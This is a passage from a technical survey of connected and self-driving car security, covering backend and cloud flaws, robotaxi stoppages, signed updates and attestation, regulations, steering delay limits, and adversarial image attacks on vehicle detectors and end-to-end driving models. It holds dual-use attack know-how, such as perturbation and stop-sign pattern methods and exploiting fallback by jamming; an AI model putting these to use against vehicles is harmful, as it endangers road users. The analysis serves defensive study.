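Roadside units are also attractive targets. Zhang, Mao and Feng warn that an attacker could change a vehicle's behaviour by attacking infrastructure sensors instead of those on the vehicle. An attacker has time to study a fixed sensor's view, and a fixed camera provides the still background needed for the pedestrian-erasing method tested in Clemson. If cars trust official equipment more than they trust one another, a roadside unit that reports a false pedestrian could stop every connected car that passes.

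An ordinary fault can spread in the same way. A roadside camera pointing one degree off its recorded direction misplaces an object 50 metres away by almost 0.9 metres, more than the half-metre shifts that caused false braking in simulation. All the cars that use the camera would receive the same error, so comparing their data would not reveal it. A car that can see the object with its own sensors could notice the mismatch and report it to the operator.

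## Weaknesses in the apps, accounts and servers behind the fleet

A backend is the set of servers, accounts and programming interfaces that a manufacturer or operator uses to serve its fleet. An attacker who breaks into one does not need to forge messages, because the backend will send the car genuine ones. Wang, Ning and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* that a connected car interacts with an average of 5.1 cloud platforms, which handle remote control, software updates and authentication.

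| Function | Ordinary use | What an intruder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock and start | The owner's phone app | Steal the car or its contents |
| Locate | Find a parked car | Follow a person's movements |
| Update | Repair the software | Install altered software, if the car accepts it |
| Route | Send a robotaxi to a passenger | Gather many cars in one street |
| Stop | Immobilise a stolen car | Block roads |
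| Detect or plan (with offloading) | Use a larger model | Hide a pedestrian or invent one |

The first five actions happen only occasionally, and people quickly notice the effects of some of them. A remote detector, however, may send results ten times a second, and the car routinely acts on them. An intruder could replace the model with one that misses pedestrians at a single crossing but is accurate everywhere else. The model's average accuracy would hardly change, so the operator's ordinary monitoring might not reveal the replacement.

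An attacker who controlled the update system used to repair a fleet could damage every car in it, so the potential harm grows with the fleet's size. Waymo had 4,488 vehicles in November 2026, when it recalled all of them because its robotaxis had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

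### Counting reported flaws

The most recent count, *Mapping the landscape of software vulnerabilities in connected vehicles* (September 2026), covers 413 flaws in automotive software reported from January 2022 to September 2024. Srijita Basu and four colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology took the records from the US National Vulnerability Database, checked them against other sources, and sorted them by the software affected, the severity and the stage of development at which each flaw arose (Öz, 2026, *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*).

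External applications accounted for 36.2% of the flaws, or about 150. Chips and embedded software made up 23.5%, and telematics, the software that records and transmits data about the car, 14.8%. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services* that about 45% of the flaws were rated high severity. According to the university, the share of flaws in apps, websites and cloud services is nearly three times what it was in the previous decade. Many of the weaknesses were ordinary. Delaryd (2026) reports in *Uppkopplade bilar öppnar dörren för hackare* that Basu was surprised to find passwords that nobody had changed since installation.

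A growing share doesn't have to mean an equal growth in danger, because it also rises when reports about other parts of the car fall. Basu and Staron (2025), in *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities*, published yearly figures for a separate set of 1,663 flaws that show both effects:

| | 2018–2021 | 2022–September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| External applications, reports per year | 16 | 61 |
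| Chips and embedded software, reports per year | 226 | 43 |
| External applications, share of all flaws | 6% | 32% |
| External applications, share leaving out chips | 28% | 41% |

Reports about external applications increased almost fourfold, but their share rose so sharply mostly because chip reports fell. Chip reports had been unusually high in 2019 because of many entries for Qualcomm products.

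The "external applications" category in the 2025 paper is broader than backends and includes charging, car rental and dealership software. However, the database probably understates the problem, because it mainly lists flaws in software that customers install. When a manufacturer fixes its own server, customers have nothing to install, and the manufacturer often never requests an entry.

The study also doesn't measure how many cars an attacker could break into. Only 17 relevant flaws from the period were in the US cybersecurity agency's catalogue of flaws known to have been exploited, and most of the 413 appeared in none of the exploitation records that the team checked. That is some reassurance, though attackers may have exploited other flaws without being detected. Basu told Öz that the findings don't mean that every flaw gives access to driving controls.

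Wang and colleagues offer stronger evidence that attackers can exploit backend flaws in practice, because their findings come from tests on real cars. In eight competitions held in China between January 2023 and April 2024, teams searched 48 vehicles from 19 manufacturers for flaws without internal documentation. Each team practised on one car and its app, then had to repeat the attack on another car of the same model, to which it had no legitimate access. The competitions and separate reports from researchers produced 649 flaws that the organisers could reproduce.

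Cloud platforms accounted for 245 of the weaknesses, or 37.8%. Of those, 95 were access-control failures. Among these, 57 let people in without permission, 31 came from weak passwords, and 7 allowed an attacker to pose as someone else. Another 53 of the cloud weaknesses leaked information. The worst of the access-control failures received the paper's highest risk rating.

These percentages partly reflect where the contestants chose to look, and most contestants came from security companies and universities with experience in this kind of work. None of the cars was a robotaxi. Three quarters had driver assistance that a person must supervise constantly, and the rest could at most drive themselves under limited conditions with a driver ready to take over. Still, the contests and the Swedish count used quite different methods, and in both, more than a third of the flaws were outside the car.

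### Demonstrations, exposures and attacks

In the best-known demonstration, in 2015, security researchers remotely entered the infotainment system of a Jeep Cherokee, which runs navigation and entertainment, and from there took control of the steering, brakes and accelerator. Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States to fix the flaw. The flaw was in the car rather than in a backend, but the demonstration showed that an attacker could reach a car's driving controls through its entertainment system.

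More recent demonstrations have gone through manufacturers' servers. Wang and colleagues recount that in September 2024, Rivera and colleagues disclosed an authorisation flaw in Kia's systems. An attacker who knew only a car's licence plate could remotely control functions such as unlocking, starting and locating the car, but not steering. In January 2025, Sam Curry and Shubham Shah disclosed a flaw in a Subaru employee portal that gave access to similar commands and to a year of each car's location history. Subaru had fixed the flaw within a day of hearing from them.

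In the Volkswagen case of December 2024, data from about 800,000 electric Volkswagens, Audis, Seats and Skodas had been open to the internet for months. The data included precise positions and the owners' home addresses, email addresses and telephone numbers. Delaryd writes that ethical hackers found the leak after a tip from a whistleblower and that, according to press reports, the company closed it before anyone misused the data. A stalker or burglar could have used the information, though not to steer a car.

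Publicly recorded cases of attackers maliciously using a backend to affect vehicles are rarer. In 2010 a dismissed employee of a car dealership in Austin, Texas, used a colleague's account to immobilise more than 100 customers' cars through a system the dealership had installed to deal with late payers. In September 2022 attackers sent dozens of taxis from the Russian company Yandex to one address in Moscow, causing a traffic jam. Both cases involved human-driven cars, and the attackers misused functions that the backend already had.

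No known attack has altered a remote detector or planner. There are probably few such systems on the road to attack, so the lack of known attacks is weak evidence that altering one would be hard.

### When robotaxis stopped

Backend problems have also disrupted traffic without an attack. In June 2022, about 60 robotaxis belonging to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, stopped in San Francisco after losing contact with the company's servers. The following year, around ten Cruise cars blocked a street, which the company blamed on a mobile network overloaded by a music festival.

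The Waymo stoppage of 20 December 2025 had a different cause and began when a power failure darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) puts the area without power at nearly a third of the city. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm. They got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). But requests for confirmation spiked, and Smart Cities Dive reports that they overwhelmed the company's ability to respond. Waymo eventually told the fleet to pull over and brought the cars back to their depots in waves.

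A small calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 3,000 cars each ask for help once an hour and each request takes 30 seconds. On average that keeps 25 people busy, well within a staff of 70. If an outage makes 500 of the cars ask every five minutes instead, those cars alone need 50 people and the remaining 2,500 need 21. The total is 71, so a change affecting one car in six is enough for the queue to grow without limit. (The rates are invented, but 3,000 cars and 70 staff were Waymo's own figures in early 2026.)

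Answering faster would not have solved everything, because some robotaxis were blocking others. According to an analysis by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, staff may have to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the company treats each car as an independent case. Waymo responded with a software update that gives the cars more information about regional power failures, which should reduce the number of requests.

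Two later stoppages in the same city had physical causes, and the reports on them don't attribute either one to a server. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that cars ran out of charge in the traffic of 4 July 2026, and *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that others got stuck in flooded streets in November.

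An attacker might be able to reproduce the December failure without breaking into the backend. Anything that makes many cars request help at the same time would have the same effect as the dark traffic signals.

### Limiting what an intruder can reach

Least privilege means giving each account and program only the powers it needs. An owner's app account should unlock only one car, and a dealer's account should not be able to transfer cars it never sold. A server that detects objects needs only to receive images and return lists of objects, so it should have no access to the system that sends out updates. An intruder who broke into that server could still falsify the lists, but couldn't use it to take control of everything else. Many of the cloud flaws in the Chinese competitions were failures of authorisation, so least privilege is probably the cheapest improvement available.

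Basu's main advice to manufacturers is to separate the systems that drive the car from infotainment and other connected functions. *Driving into the Unknown*, a study of infotainment security, describes infotainment systems as a gateway between the car's internal networks and cloud services, the path the Jeep researchers took. Offloading complicates the advice because the driving software then has to accept data from outside. A designer can limit the risk by having the driving software accept only a list of objects in a fixed format. An intruder on the server could then still send false data about pedestrians but could not easily run programs on the car.

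Data can also pass through a cloud service that neither the car nor the remote operator controls. Zhang and colleagues, whose roadside software monitored the Ann Arbor roundabout, developed a defence for video sent to a remote driver. The car writes a small encrypted mark into each frame, containing a secret number, the frame's sequence number, the time and the car's position, which lets the receiver detect injected frames. They chose this method because they expected encrypting the whole video to add too much delay, although the delay is negligible for compressed frames. Unlike an ordinary authentication tag, the mark doesn't protect the rest of the picture.

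### Proving which software runs

A signed update protects the car even if an intruder controls the server that delivers it. The manufacturer computes a signature from the update file with a secret key, ideally on a machine with no internet connection. The car holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them, and refuses any file that fails the check. It should also refuse versions older than the one it has, because an intruder could otherwise send an old version with a valid signature and a known flaw.

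Uptane, an open design for vehicle updates, uses two sets of keys. The offline keys sign the approved software, and the online keys sign the instructions for which version each car should receive. An intruder who captures the online keys can withhold an update or choose the wrong approved version, but cannot make the car accept software that the offline keys have not signed.

If an attacker alters the program before the manufacturer signs it, every car will accept the altered version. Automotive IQ's *Quantitative Analysis of Vulnerabilities in Cloud-Native OTA Pipelines for Software-Defined Vehicles* divides the path from development to the car into six stages, each with its own security risks.

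Offloading creates another gap. When an operator replaces a model on a server, the car receives no file and has nothing to check. Hardware attestation can fill this gap, by letting a remote machine prove what software it has loaded. It usually relies on a chip that resists tampering and works as follows:

1. Before the server runs a piece of software, it computes a hash of it, a short value that changes completely if any part of the software changes.
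2. The chip combines this hash with a value m that it already holds: m_new = H(m_old ‖ H(software)), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end.
3. The car, or a separate checking service, sends the chip a random number.
4. The chip signs the random number and m with a key that never leaves it.
5. The checker compares m with the value for approved software and lets the car send its images only if they match.

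Software can add to m but cannot return it to an earlier value, so a program that ran early in the sequence can't erase the record that it ran. The random number prevents an intruder from replaying an old answer. The check happens when the car connects, so it need not delay individual frames.

The proof covers only what the operator includes in the hash. If the operator leaves out the model's parameter file, an intruder can swap the model and still pass. Attestation also describes the software as it was when loaded, so an intruder who takes over a running program may not change m. Nor does attestation show that the model is good. A server could prove that it runs the approved YOLOv8 and still miss a pedestrian because of an adversarial perturbation.

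### What the rules require

UN Regulation 155 is the main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity. It applies in countries that have adopted it, such as EU members and Japan. According to the event organiser IQPC, it has covered all newly produced vehicles there since July 2024, except special-purpose and small-series vehicles, which it covers from July 2026. A manufacturer must run a certified system for managing cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life, and must show that it has applied the system to each vehicle type before selling that type. A companion rule, Regulation 156, sets similar requirements for software updates.

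Regulation 155 covers backend servers in its annex of threats, which includes the use of a server to attack a vehicle, the interruption of a server that a vehicle depends on, and the loss of data held on servers. The countermeasures include controls against insiders and unauthorised access, and a means of recovery where a server is critical to a service. The manufacturer must also manage risks from its suppliers and service providers. However, the annex describes most measures in general terms, and it doesn't prescribe attestation or limit the commands a server may send to a car.

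ISO/SAE 21434 is an engineering standard for finding, rating and reducing cyber risks from a vehicle's design to its retirement. IQPC calls compliance a prerequisite for selling cars in most regions, whereas Highways News' *Connected cars’ security issues highlighted in new report* describes such standards as often voluntary. Both descriptions are defensible, because the standard has no legal force of its own but manufacturers commonly use it to show that they meet Regulation 155. Its scope is a bigger problem for offloading, because it covers the vehicle's electronics and software but not outside systems, although engineers may take those systems into account. IQPC expects a second edition by 2028.

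China's GB 44495 is more concrete because, besides requiring a management system, it sets technical requirements with tests for outside connections, communications, updates and stored data. It has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026 and extends to existing types in 2028. For example, the car must verify the identity of the manufacturer's cloud platform, which protects against an impostor but not against a genuine platform that has been compromised.

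In January 2025, the US Department of Commerce issued a connected-vehicle rule that bars passenger cars whose communication or automated-driving software has certain ties to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027. The rule extends to communication hardware from model year 2030. It could keep out a supplier that a hostile government controls, but it sets no security standard for an American company's servers. The federal road-safety agency advises layered protection, but its guidance is not legally binding.

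None of the four lists adversarial inputs to neural networks as a threat. Regulation 155 comes closest, because manufacturers must assess the threats in its annex "as well as any other relevant risk". An approval authority could reasonably ask about altered signs or perturbed images under that phrase, but the regulation sets no test or required score for them. *Connected cars' security issues* similarly concludes that no single framework covers every kind of threat and that responsibility for suppliers is a weak spot.

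The EU's AI Act names adversarial examples and data poisoning, and requires high-risk AI systems to have measures against them. But it leaves vehicles largely to the existing type-approval laws, and EU lawmakers only have to take its requirements into account when they write future vehicle rules.

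## What the car does when answers are wrong or late

An altered image or a delayed message endangers people only if it changes how the car moves. Some detection errors never affect the car's movement because the software also uses what it detected a moment earlier. Others grow because each wrong movement changes what the camera records next.

### Why delay makes a car weave

Suppose a car drifts left and a remote controller tells it to steer right. If the command arrives late, the car is still steering right when it gets back to the centre of the lane, so it crosses to the other side. The next correction is late too. The swings shrink if the delay is short, but if it is long they grow until the car leaves the lane.

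Engineers find the limit by calculating how the steering loop responds to regular weaving at a frequency of ω radians per second, where one full weave is 2π radians, or 360 degrees. A delay of τ seconds makes the correction lag by ωτ radians, so the same delay matters more for fast weaving than for slow drifting.

A steering loop corrects slow drifts strongly and fast movements weakly. At the crossover frequency, the correction is exactly as strong as the error. The phase margin is the extra lag that the loop can tolerate at that frequency before the correction comes half a cycle late. A correction that late pushes the car the way it is already going, and the weaving never dies out. *A Tutorial On Autonomous Vehicle Steering Controller Design, Simulation and Implementation* (2018) describes the phase margin as room for time delays, and the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) gives the conversion:

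tolerable delay = phase margin / crossover frequency.

For example, a control loop with a phase margin of 45 degrees (0.785 radians) and a crossover frequency of 3 radians per second can tolerate a delay of 0.785 / 3 ≈ 0.26 seconds. This is an eighth of the time one weave takes at that frequency, about 2.1 seconds, because 45 degrees is an eighth of a circle.

Any delay between the camera and the wheels uses up part of this allowance, unless the designer already counted it when calculating the margin. In San Francisco, the median network delay plus the remote model's running time was 186 ms, which would use 32 of the 45 degrees. The 90th-percentile figure, 454 ms, would exceed all 45. A single late answer would probably do little harm, because the swings take time to build up, but on real drives late answers came in clusters.

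A controller that reacts more gently has a lower crossover frequency, so it tolerates more delay but follows bends less closely. At a given steering angle, a faster car moves sideways sooner. Higher speed therefore raises the crossover frequency and reduces the tolerance for delay, unless the controller steers more gently to compensate.

The formula gives the limit of stability for a constant delay, and a car would noticeably weave well before reaching that limit. *Adaptive Control* suggests designing the controller to tolerate a delay of at least one control interval, which is 0.1 seconds at ten updates a second. That may be enough for a computer inside the car, but a controller that only just met the guideline would be unstable at the median San Francisco delay.

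### How much delay cars tolerated in tests

Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, measured how much delay one remote controller could tolerate in the CARLA simulator. The controller steered a car at 30 km/h by detecting lane markings in a delayed video stream. They made 180 runs, 30 for each combination of delays. With 150 ms of added video delay, the route completion rate was still 100%. At 225 ms it was below 50%, although the car travels only about 60 cm in the extra 75 ms.

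Also delaying the returning commands made failures more frequent. The formula predicts this because it depends on the total delay, not where in the loop it occurs. Khalil and Kwon kept each delay constant and left out packet loss, so the test did not include the bursts of delay that occur on mobile networks.

Other systems failed at very different delays. In *eCAV* (2025), a nearby server calculated the points that simulated cars should drive through. The cars missed their control requirements at a delay of only 51 ms because the server had planned from out-of-date information. The team then made the server plan further ahead. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) reports that a remotely driven vehicle sometimes took 750 ms to follow a steering command, partly because of its own steering system. The paper concludes that the system is safe only below 20 km/h. At that speed, a vehicle travels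 about four metres in 750 ms.

Delay does much less harm when the car itself makes the fast corrections. In *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles*, Ding and Eskandarian (2026) sent the remote driver's commands over the network to a controller on the vehicle, which carried them out. In simulated lane changes at 60 km/h, the vehicle strayed up to 0.19 metres from the centre of its new lane with a typical delay of about 60 ms, and up to 0.39 metres with 500 ms. No single delay is therefore safe for all cars, and delay is most dangerous when the corrections that keep the car in its lane have to travel over the network.

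### A robot car steered by a server

The network was part of that loop in the experiment by Al Islam and El-Wakeel at West Virginia University, published in April 2026. Their car was a Duckiebot, a small robot used in teaching and research. It sent 640 × 640-pixel images to a workstation, where YOLOv8 detected signs, traffic lights and vehicles, and a second neural network traced the lane. A standard feedback controller on the same machine calculated the speed and turning rate. The car followed these commands and had no detector of its own.

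The workstation they call a cloud server seems to have been on the same local network as the car, judging by the addresses in their traffic recording. The delays they added were therefore probably most of the network delay in the loop.

They trained the smallest version of YOLOv8 on 70% of 2,414 labelled images from the robot's camera and kept the rest for testing. The table shows the results for the largest perturbation budget, ε = 0.04. The last two columns can be calculated from the precision and recall.

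| Attack | Precision | Recall | Objects found per 100 real ones | False reports per 100 real objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.68 | 68 | 25 |
| FGSM | 0.38 | 0.46 | 46 | 75 |
| PGD | 0.22 | 0.15 | 15 | 53 |

PGD hid most of the objects and doubled the number of false reports. FGSM hid fewer objects but tripled the false reports. At half this budget, PGD often made the detector label stop signs and traffic lights as vehicles. Each mistake of this kind counts as both a missed object and a false report. A car relying on these results might drive through a stop sign and then brake for a vehicle that isn't there.

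Al Islam and El-Wakeel did not show this happening, however. They measured precision and recall on the test images and reported no drives with altered images. The attacker who altered the images was already inside the server and could have changed the steering command directly, which would have been easier and more reliable. The pixel values the paper gives for the two smaller budgets are too low, as is the value for the budget of 0.04.

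For the network attacks, the robot drove around a track with three stop signs and one traffic light while software delayed or discarded messages between the robot and the server.

| Network condition | Path | Stop signs obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | Kept to its lane | 3 of 3 |
| 100 ms delay | Slightly off near corners | 3 of 3 |
| 150 ms delay | Weaving, mainly at intersections | 0 of 3 |
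| 250 ms delay | Left the lane, laps unfinished | 0 of 3 |
| 0.5% packet loss | Slightly off near corners | 2 of 3 |
| 2% packet loss | Weaving, mainly at intersections | 1 of 3 |
| 5% packet loss | Left the lane, laps unfinished | 1 of 3 |

The stop-sign results come from the paper's table, which its text contradicts in two places. According to the text, the car stopped at all three signs with 0.5% loss, and violations were just beginning to appear at 150 ms, mostly at the later signs. In both versions the car does worse as conditions deteriorate, but the point of failure differs.

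Small loss rates could do this much damage because the car used TCP, which delays data when packets are lost. The 23-packet frame from the earlier example would lose at least one packet 11% of the time at 0.5% loss and 69% of the time at 5%.

A 150 ms delay alone probably doesn't explain the missed stops, because a robot moving at half a metre per second, a plausible speed for its size, travels less than 8 cm in that time. The weaving may have turned the camera away from the signs, or frames may have queued up, making the real delay much longer.

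The paper does not give the car's speed or the number of runs, so each result could come from a single lap. It also doesn't say whether the delay was added in one direction or both, and adding it in both could double the total. Al Islam and El-Wakeel conclude that image attacks and network attacks make each other worse, which is plausible, but they show no measurement of the two together. The experiment does show that a car without local fallback can leave its lane even when nobody has tampered with its images.

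### Attacks inside a robot car

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, published by researchers at Cal Poly Pomona in March 2026, makes a similar comparison, but its cars ran the driving model on board. A neural network used the camera image to predict a point on the road to aim for, and a simple controller turned this into a steering command. The team ran ten trials per attack, each with five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds of attack. The measurements below come from the more powerful of the team's two robots.

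Steering deviation is the average difference between the steering commands during the attack and the mean command in a run without one. It is measured in the controller's own units, and normal driving scored 0.018.

| Attack | Steering deviation | Fall in frame rate |
|---|---|---|
| Altered steering commands | 0.72 | 0.3% |
| PGD | 0.42 | 68.5% |
| Synthetic road image | 0.34 | 0.8% |
| Lane lines projected onto the track | 0.27 | none |
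| FGSM | 0.27 | 21.1% |
| Random noise in the image | 0.20 | 1.2% |
| Discarded frames | 0.08 | 74.8% |
| Added delay | 0.07 | 75.4% |

Altering the commands had the largest effect on steering and needed almost no computing. The size of that effect is also the least certain, because the standard deviation was nearly as large as the average, and this is the only attack whose effect on steering the paper does not mark as statistically significant. The effect depends directly on which command the attacker sends.

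The image attacks were clearly visible. The budget was 1 in the model's normalised units, which allowed each colour value to change by about 57 on the 0-to-255 scale, although an excerpt from the experiment's log lists a budget of 0.3, or about 17. PGD started from a random point within the budget and took ten steps of 0.01, so the calculated part of the attack could move each value by only about 6. Most of the change was probably random noise, which by itself caused about half as much steering deviation as the full attack.

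PGD also increased the processing time by 3,360%, because the car's own computer calculated the attack during the drive. An attacker who prepared the perturbation elsewhere would not cause this slowdown. The slowdown may also have contributed to the steering errors, so the 0.42 may overstate the effect of the altered pixels.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree about delay

Delay made the West Virginia car leave its lane but barely changed the Pomona steering figures. The main reason is probably that the Pomona team measured steering deviation, which is how far steering commands differ from their mean. If a car makes every steering movement half a second late, its commands still differ from the mean by the same amount, so the deviation stays low until the car starts to correct its own swings. The Pomona team acknowledges that it did not measure the car's path, lane departures or collisions.

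The delays may also have differed in length. The Pomona paper does not give the added delay in milliseconds, but a 75% fall from the camera's 30 frames a second leaves about 135 ms between frames. Khalil and Kwon's simulated car still finished every route with 150 ms of added delay. In West Virginia, the added delay came on top of the time needed to send the image and run two neural networks on the server.

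The tasks differed as well. At one weave every two seconds, an eight-second attack leaves time for only about four swings. The Pomona cars followed a road and did not have to stop at signs, so a late reaction could not count as a violation. The two results are compatible, and the low Pomona figure does not show that steering from a server is safe.

### Missed signs that did not cause violations

A detector can fail often without the car doing anything wrong. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed full-size stop signs with patterns from published attacks. They filmed the signs along a road at distances from 45 metres down to 4 metres and recorded how often several detectors found them at each distance. They then fed detections at the same rates to a simulated car whose software included a tracker and Apollo's planner.

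They made ten runs at each of three speeds, from 25 to 35 mph. None of the attacks made the car pass the stop line, although the most successful one had a misdetection rate of 71%. The detailed results for that attack, against a detector called YOLOv2, show why:

| Distance to the sign | Ordinary sign found | Altered sign found |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90% |
| 10–15 m | 71% | 76% |
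| 15–20 m | 31% | 35% |
| 20–45 m | 0% | 0% |

The 71% is an average over nine distance bands. The same average for the ordinary sign is 66%, because this detector never found a stop sign more than 20 metres away. The attack therefore added only about five percentage points.

The tracker also protected the car, because it drops an object only after several misses in a row. Wang and colleagues list six frames as Apollo's setting and forty as that of a research tracker. If a detector misses a sign in 71% of frames, independently each time, the chance of six misses in a row is 0.71⁶, or about 13%, and the chance of forty is about one in a million. In Wang and colleagues' runs, the tracker always had a record of the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance.

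This protection is weaker for a car that offloads detection. A simple tracker treats a frame whose answer never arrived the same as a frame in which the detector found nothing, so an attacker who delays some answers would need to hide the sign in fewer frames.

### Attacks designed around braking distance

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks. Earlier designers had trained their patterns on all apparent sizes of the sign equally. A sign's width in the image is

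s = L·f / D,

where L is its real width, f the camera's focal length and D the distance. For a car approaching at a steady speed, the number of frames at each size is proportional to 1/s², so the camera records far more frames of a small, distant sign than of a large, near one. They weighted the training to match. They also limited it to the stretch that matters, between the point where the detector can first find the sign and the last point where the car can still brake in time.

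The new patterns increased the rate at which the simulated car ran the stop sign by about 70 percentage points on average. Against YOLOv5, the violation rate was 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph and 100% at 35 mph. A faster car has to start braking farther from the sign, where the sign looks smaller and is easier to hide.

Attacks involving pedestrians did have an effect, unlike the earlier ones. A published T-shirt pattern led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs in its original form and 82% after a redesign. Whether a high misdetection rate causes a driving failure therefore depends mainly on whether the misses occur in the stretch before the car must brake.

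On commercial cars, 28 of the 30 combinations of attack, sign and car model in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* had no effect. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 52%. The cars' memory for detected signs, the likely reason, lasts until they have passed the sign. If a car has n chances to detect a sign and an attack succeeds each time with probability p, then

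chance of hiding a real sign = pⁿ

chance of inventing a false one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.5 and n = 10, an attacker succeeds in hiding a sign 0.1% of the time and in inventing one 99.9% of the time. The car's memory protects it against hidden signs but makes it more vulnerable to false ones, because a single false detection is enough for the attack to succeed.

### Newer closed-loop results

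Most recent closed-loop tests involve end-to-end driving models, which have no separate tracker to correct the detector. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked two of these models in the CARLA simulator without access to their parameters. One attack added ghost objects to the camera images within a budget of 8, and the driving score of one model, Transfuser, fell from 100 to 5.4. Under the scoring rules, 5.4 is consistent with five collisions with other vehicles and running one red light. The car still finished the route and stayed within about a quarter of a metre of the lane centre, almost the same as without an attack, so a test that measured only steering would have missed nearly all of the failure.

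The exact scores are less reliable than the overall finding. All the tests used the same 1.1 km route, and attacking every fourth frame sometimes did more damage than attacking every frame. Interfuser, the other model, scored 100 under several of the attacks but 74 without one, when it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. Sahu and colleagues credit its smaller losses to a safety controller that limits its actions.

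A low driving score can also mean that the car just stopped. In *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), several existing attacks mostly froze the simulated car in place. The paper's own attack gradually pushed the car more than ten metres off its route. A frozen car can block traffic or cause a rear-end collision, but one that keeps moving in the wrong direction is usually more dangerous.

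*ReasonBreak* (2026) reports closed-loop attacks on Alpamayo, the NVIDIA model that reasons in words. Attacks on its planned trajectory succeeded in 72% of tests against the first version and 48% against version 1.5. Some test drives were unsafe even without an attack, and in those the attack tended to make the car leave its lane or the road sooner.

Nearly all this evidence comes from simulators. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues reviewed 21 system-level studies, most of which used a simulator. Only one of the studies reported crashes involving pedestrians.

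Wu and colleagues came closest to testing wrong and late answers together. They put one of the redesigned patterns on a stop sign in a simulator and varied how often the car's detector ran, while the controller kept using the latest result. At 40 km/h, an undefended car missed more than half of its stops, even when the pattern's brightness was partly matched to its surroundings, which weakens the attack. The car's results depended mainly on its speed, and running the detector less often made little difference.

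Slower updates did weaken the version of the defence that runs extra detectors only after a tracked object vanishes. At 40 km/h and five to ten updates a second, it missed more stops because too few frames showed the sign before the car had to brake. The version that runs several detectors all the time missed none. At 30 km/h and below, both versions stopped the car almost every time, however slow the updates were.

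## Safeguards kept on the vehicle

Local fallback, in which the car uses its own result when the remote one is late, protects it against some attacks but not others.

| Attack | Result the car acts on | Does fallback help? |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying or blocking the answer | Its own, once the deadline passes | Yes, after a wait |
| Returning a false answer on time | The false one | No |
| Altering the image on its way to the server | The server's mistaken one | No |
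| Placing a misleading pattern in the scene | The remote one if on time, otherwise its own | Only if the answer is late and the car's own detector resists the pattern |
| Slowing the car's own tracker | A late one | No |

Falling back to the vehicle's own computation does not protect against a false remote result, because the speculative design by Schafhalter and colleagues uses any remote result that arrives by the deadline instead of the local one. Neither their 2023 simulations nor the tests of *TURBO* included an attacker.

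An attacker could also exploit the fallback. Jamming the connection forces the car to use its smaller detector, whose parameters the attacker may be able to extract from a similar car. A pattern prepared for that detector could then hide an obstacle that the remote detector would have found. None of the studies described here tested jamming together with such a pattern.

### Combining the two answers

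Suppose the on-board detector misses 20% of obstacles and the remote one misses 5%. The table compares four ways of combining their reports, assuming the detectors' errors are independent. A blinded remote detector always reports an empty road.

| Rule | Missed normally | Missed with the remote detector blinded | Can a false remote obstacle stop the car? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the remote detector alone | 5% | 100% | Yes |
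| Trust the on-board detector alone | 20% | 20% | No |
| Brake if either reports an obstacle | 1% | 20% | Yes |
| Brake only if both report it | 24% | 100% | No |

The 1% (0.20 × 0.05) and 24% (1 − 0.80 × 0.95) figures assume that the two detectors miss objects independently. Real detectors often miss the same difficult objects, so a vehicle that brakes when either detector reports an obstacle would probably miss between 1% and 5% of obstacles when not under attack. The 20% cap does not depend on independence, but it holds only if the attack does not alter the on-board detector's input. A pattern on a pedestrian's coat, for example, could defeat both detectors.

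This rule also saves time. In the earlier example, the car had its own result at 302 ms but waited until 500 ms for a remote answer that did not arrive in time. If a local report is enough to trigger braking, the car can brake at 302 ms. If the local result shows a clear road, the car keeps driving and brakes later should the remote answer add an obstacle.

The disadvantage is that one false entry from the server can stop the car. Ordinary false alarms also add up. If the local detector reports a nonexistent obstacle once in 50 hours and the remote one does so once in 100, the car brakes needlessly about three times in 100 hours.

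A designer could have the car slow gently after an unconfirmed remote report while its own sensors look for the obstacle. A car travelling at 20 metres per second must brake at 3.3 metres per second squared to stop before a reported obstacle 60 metres ahead. If it slows at only 1 metre per second squared for the first second, it must then brake at 4.5, which is manageable on a dry road. With the obstacle 30 metres ahead, the same delay raises the required braking from 6.7 to 17, which no ordinary car can achieve. At short range the car must either brake at once or disregard the server, so an attacker would do best to place false obstacles close to the car and hidden from its sensors.

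### Overriding the complex system

Engineers have long used simple controllers to guard complex ones. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a common arrangement with three parts: a high-performance controller without safety guarantees, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. The monitor also needs a rule for switching back to the high-performance controller. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), it switches back only once the system is safe and stable. In a car that offloads computation, the remote detector would belong to the high-performance part, and the safe controller and monitor would stay on board.

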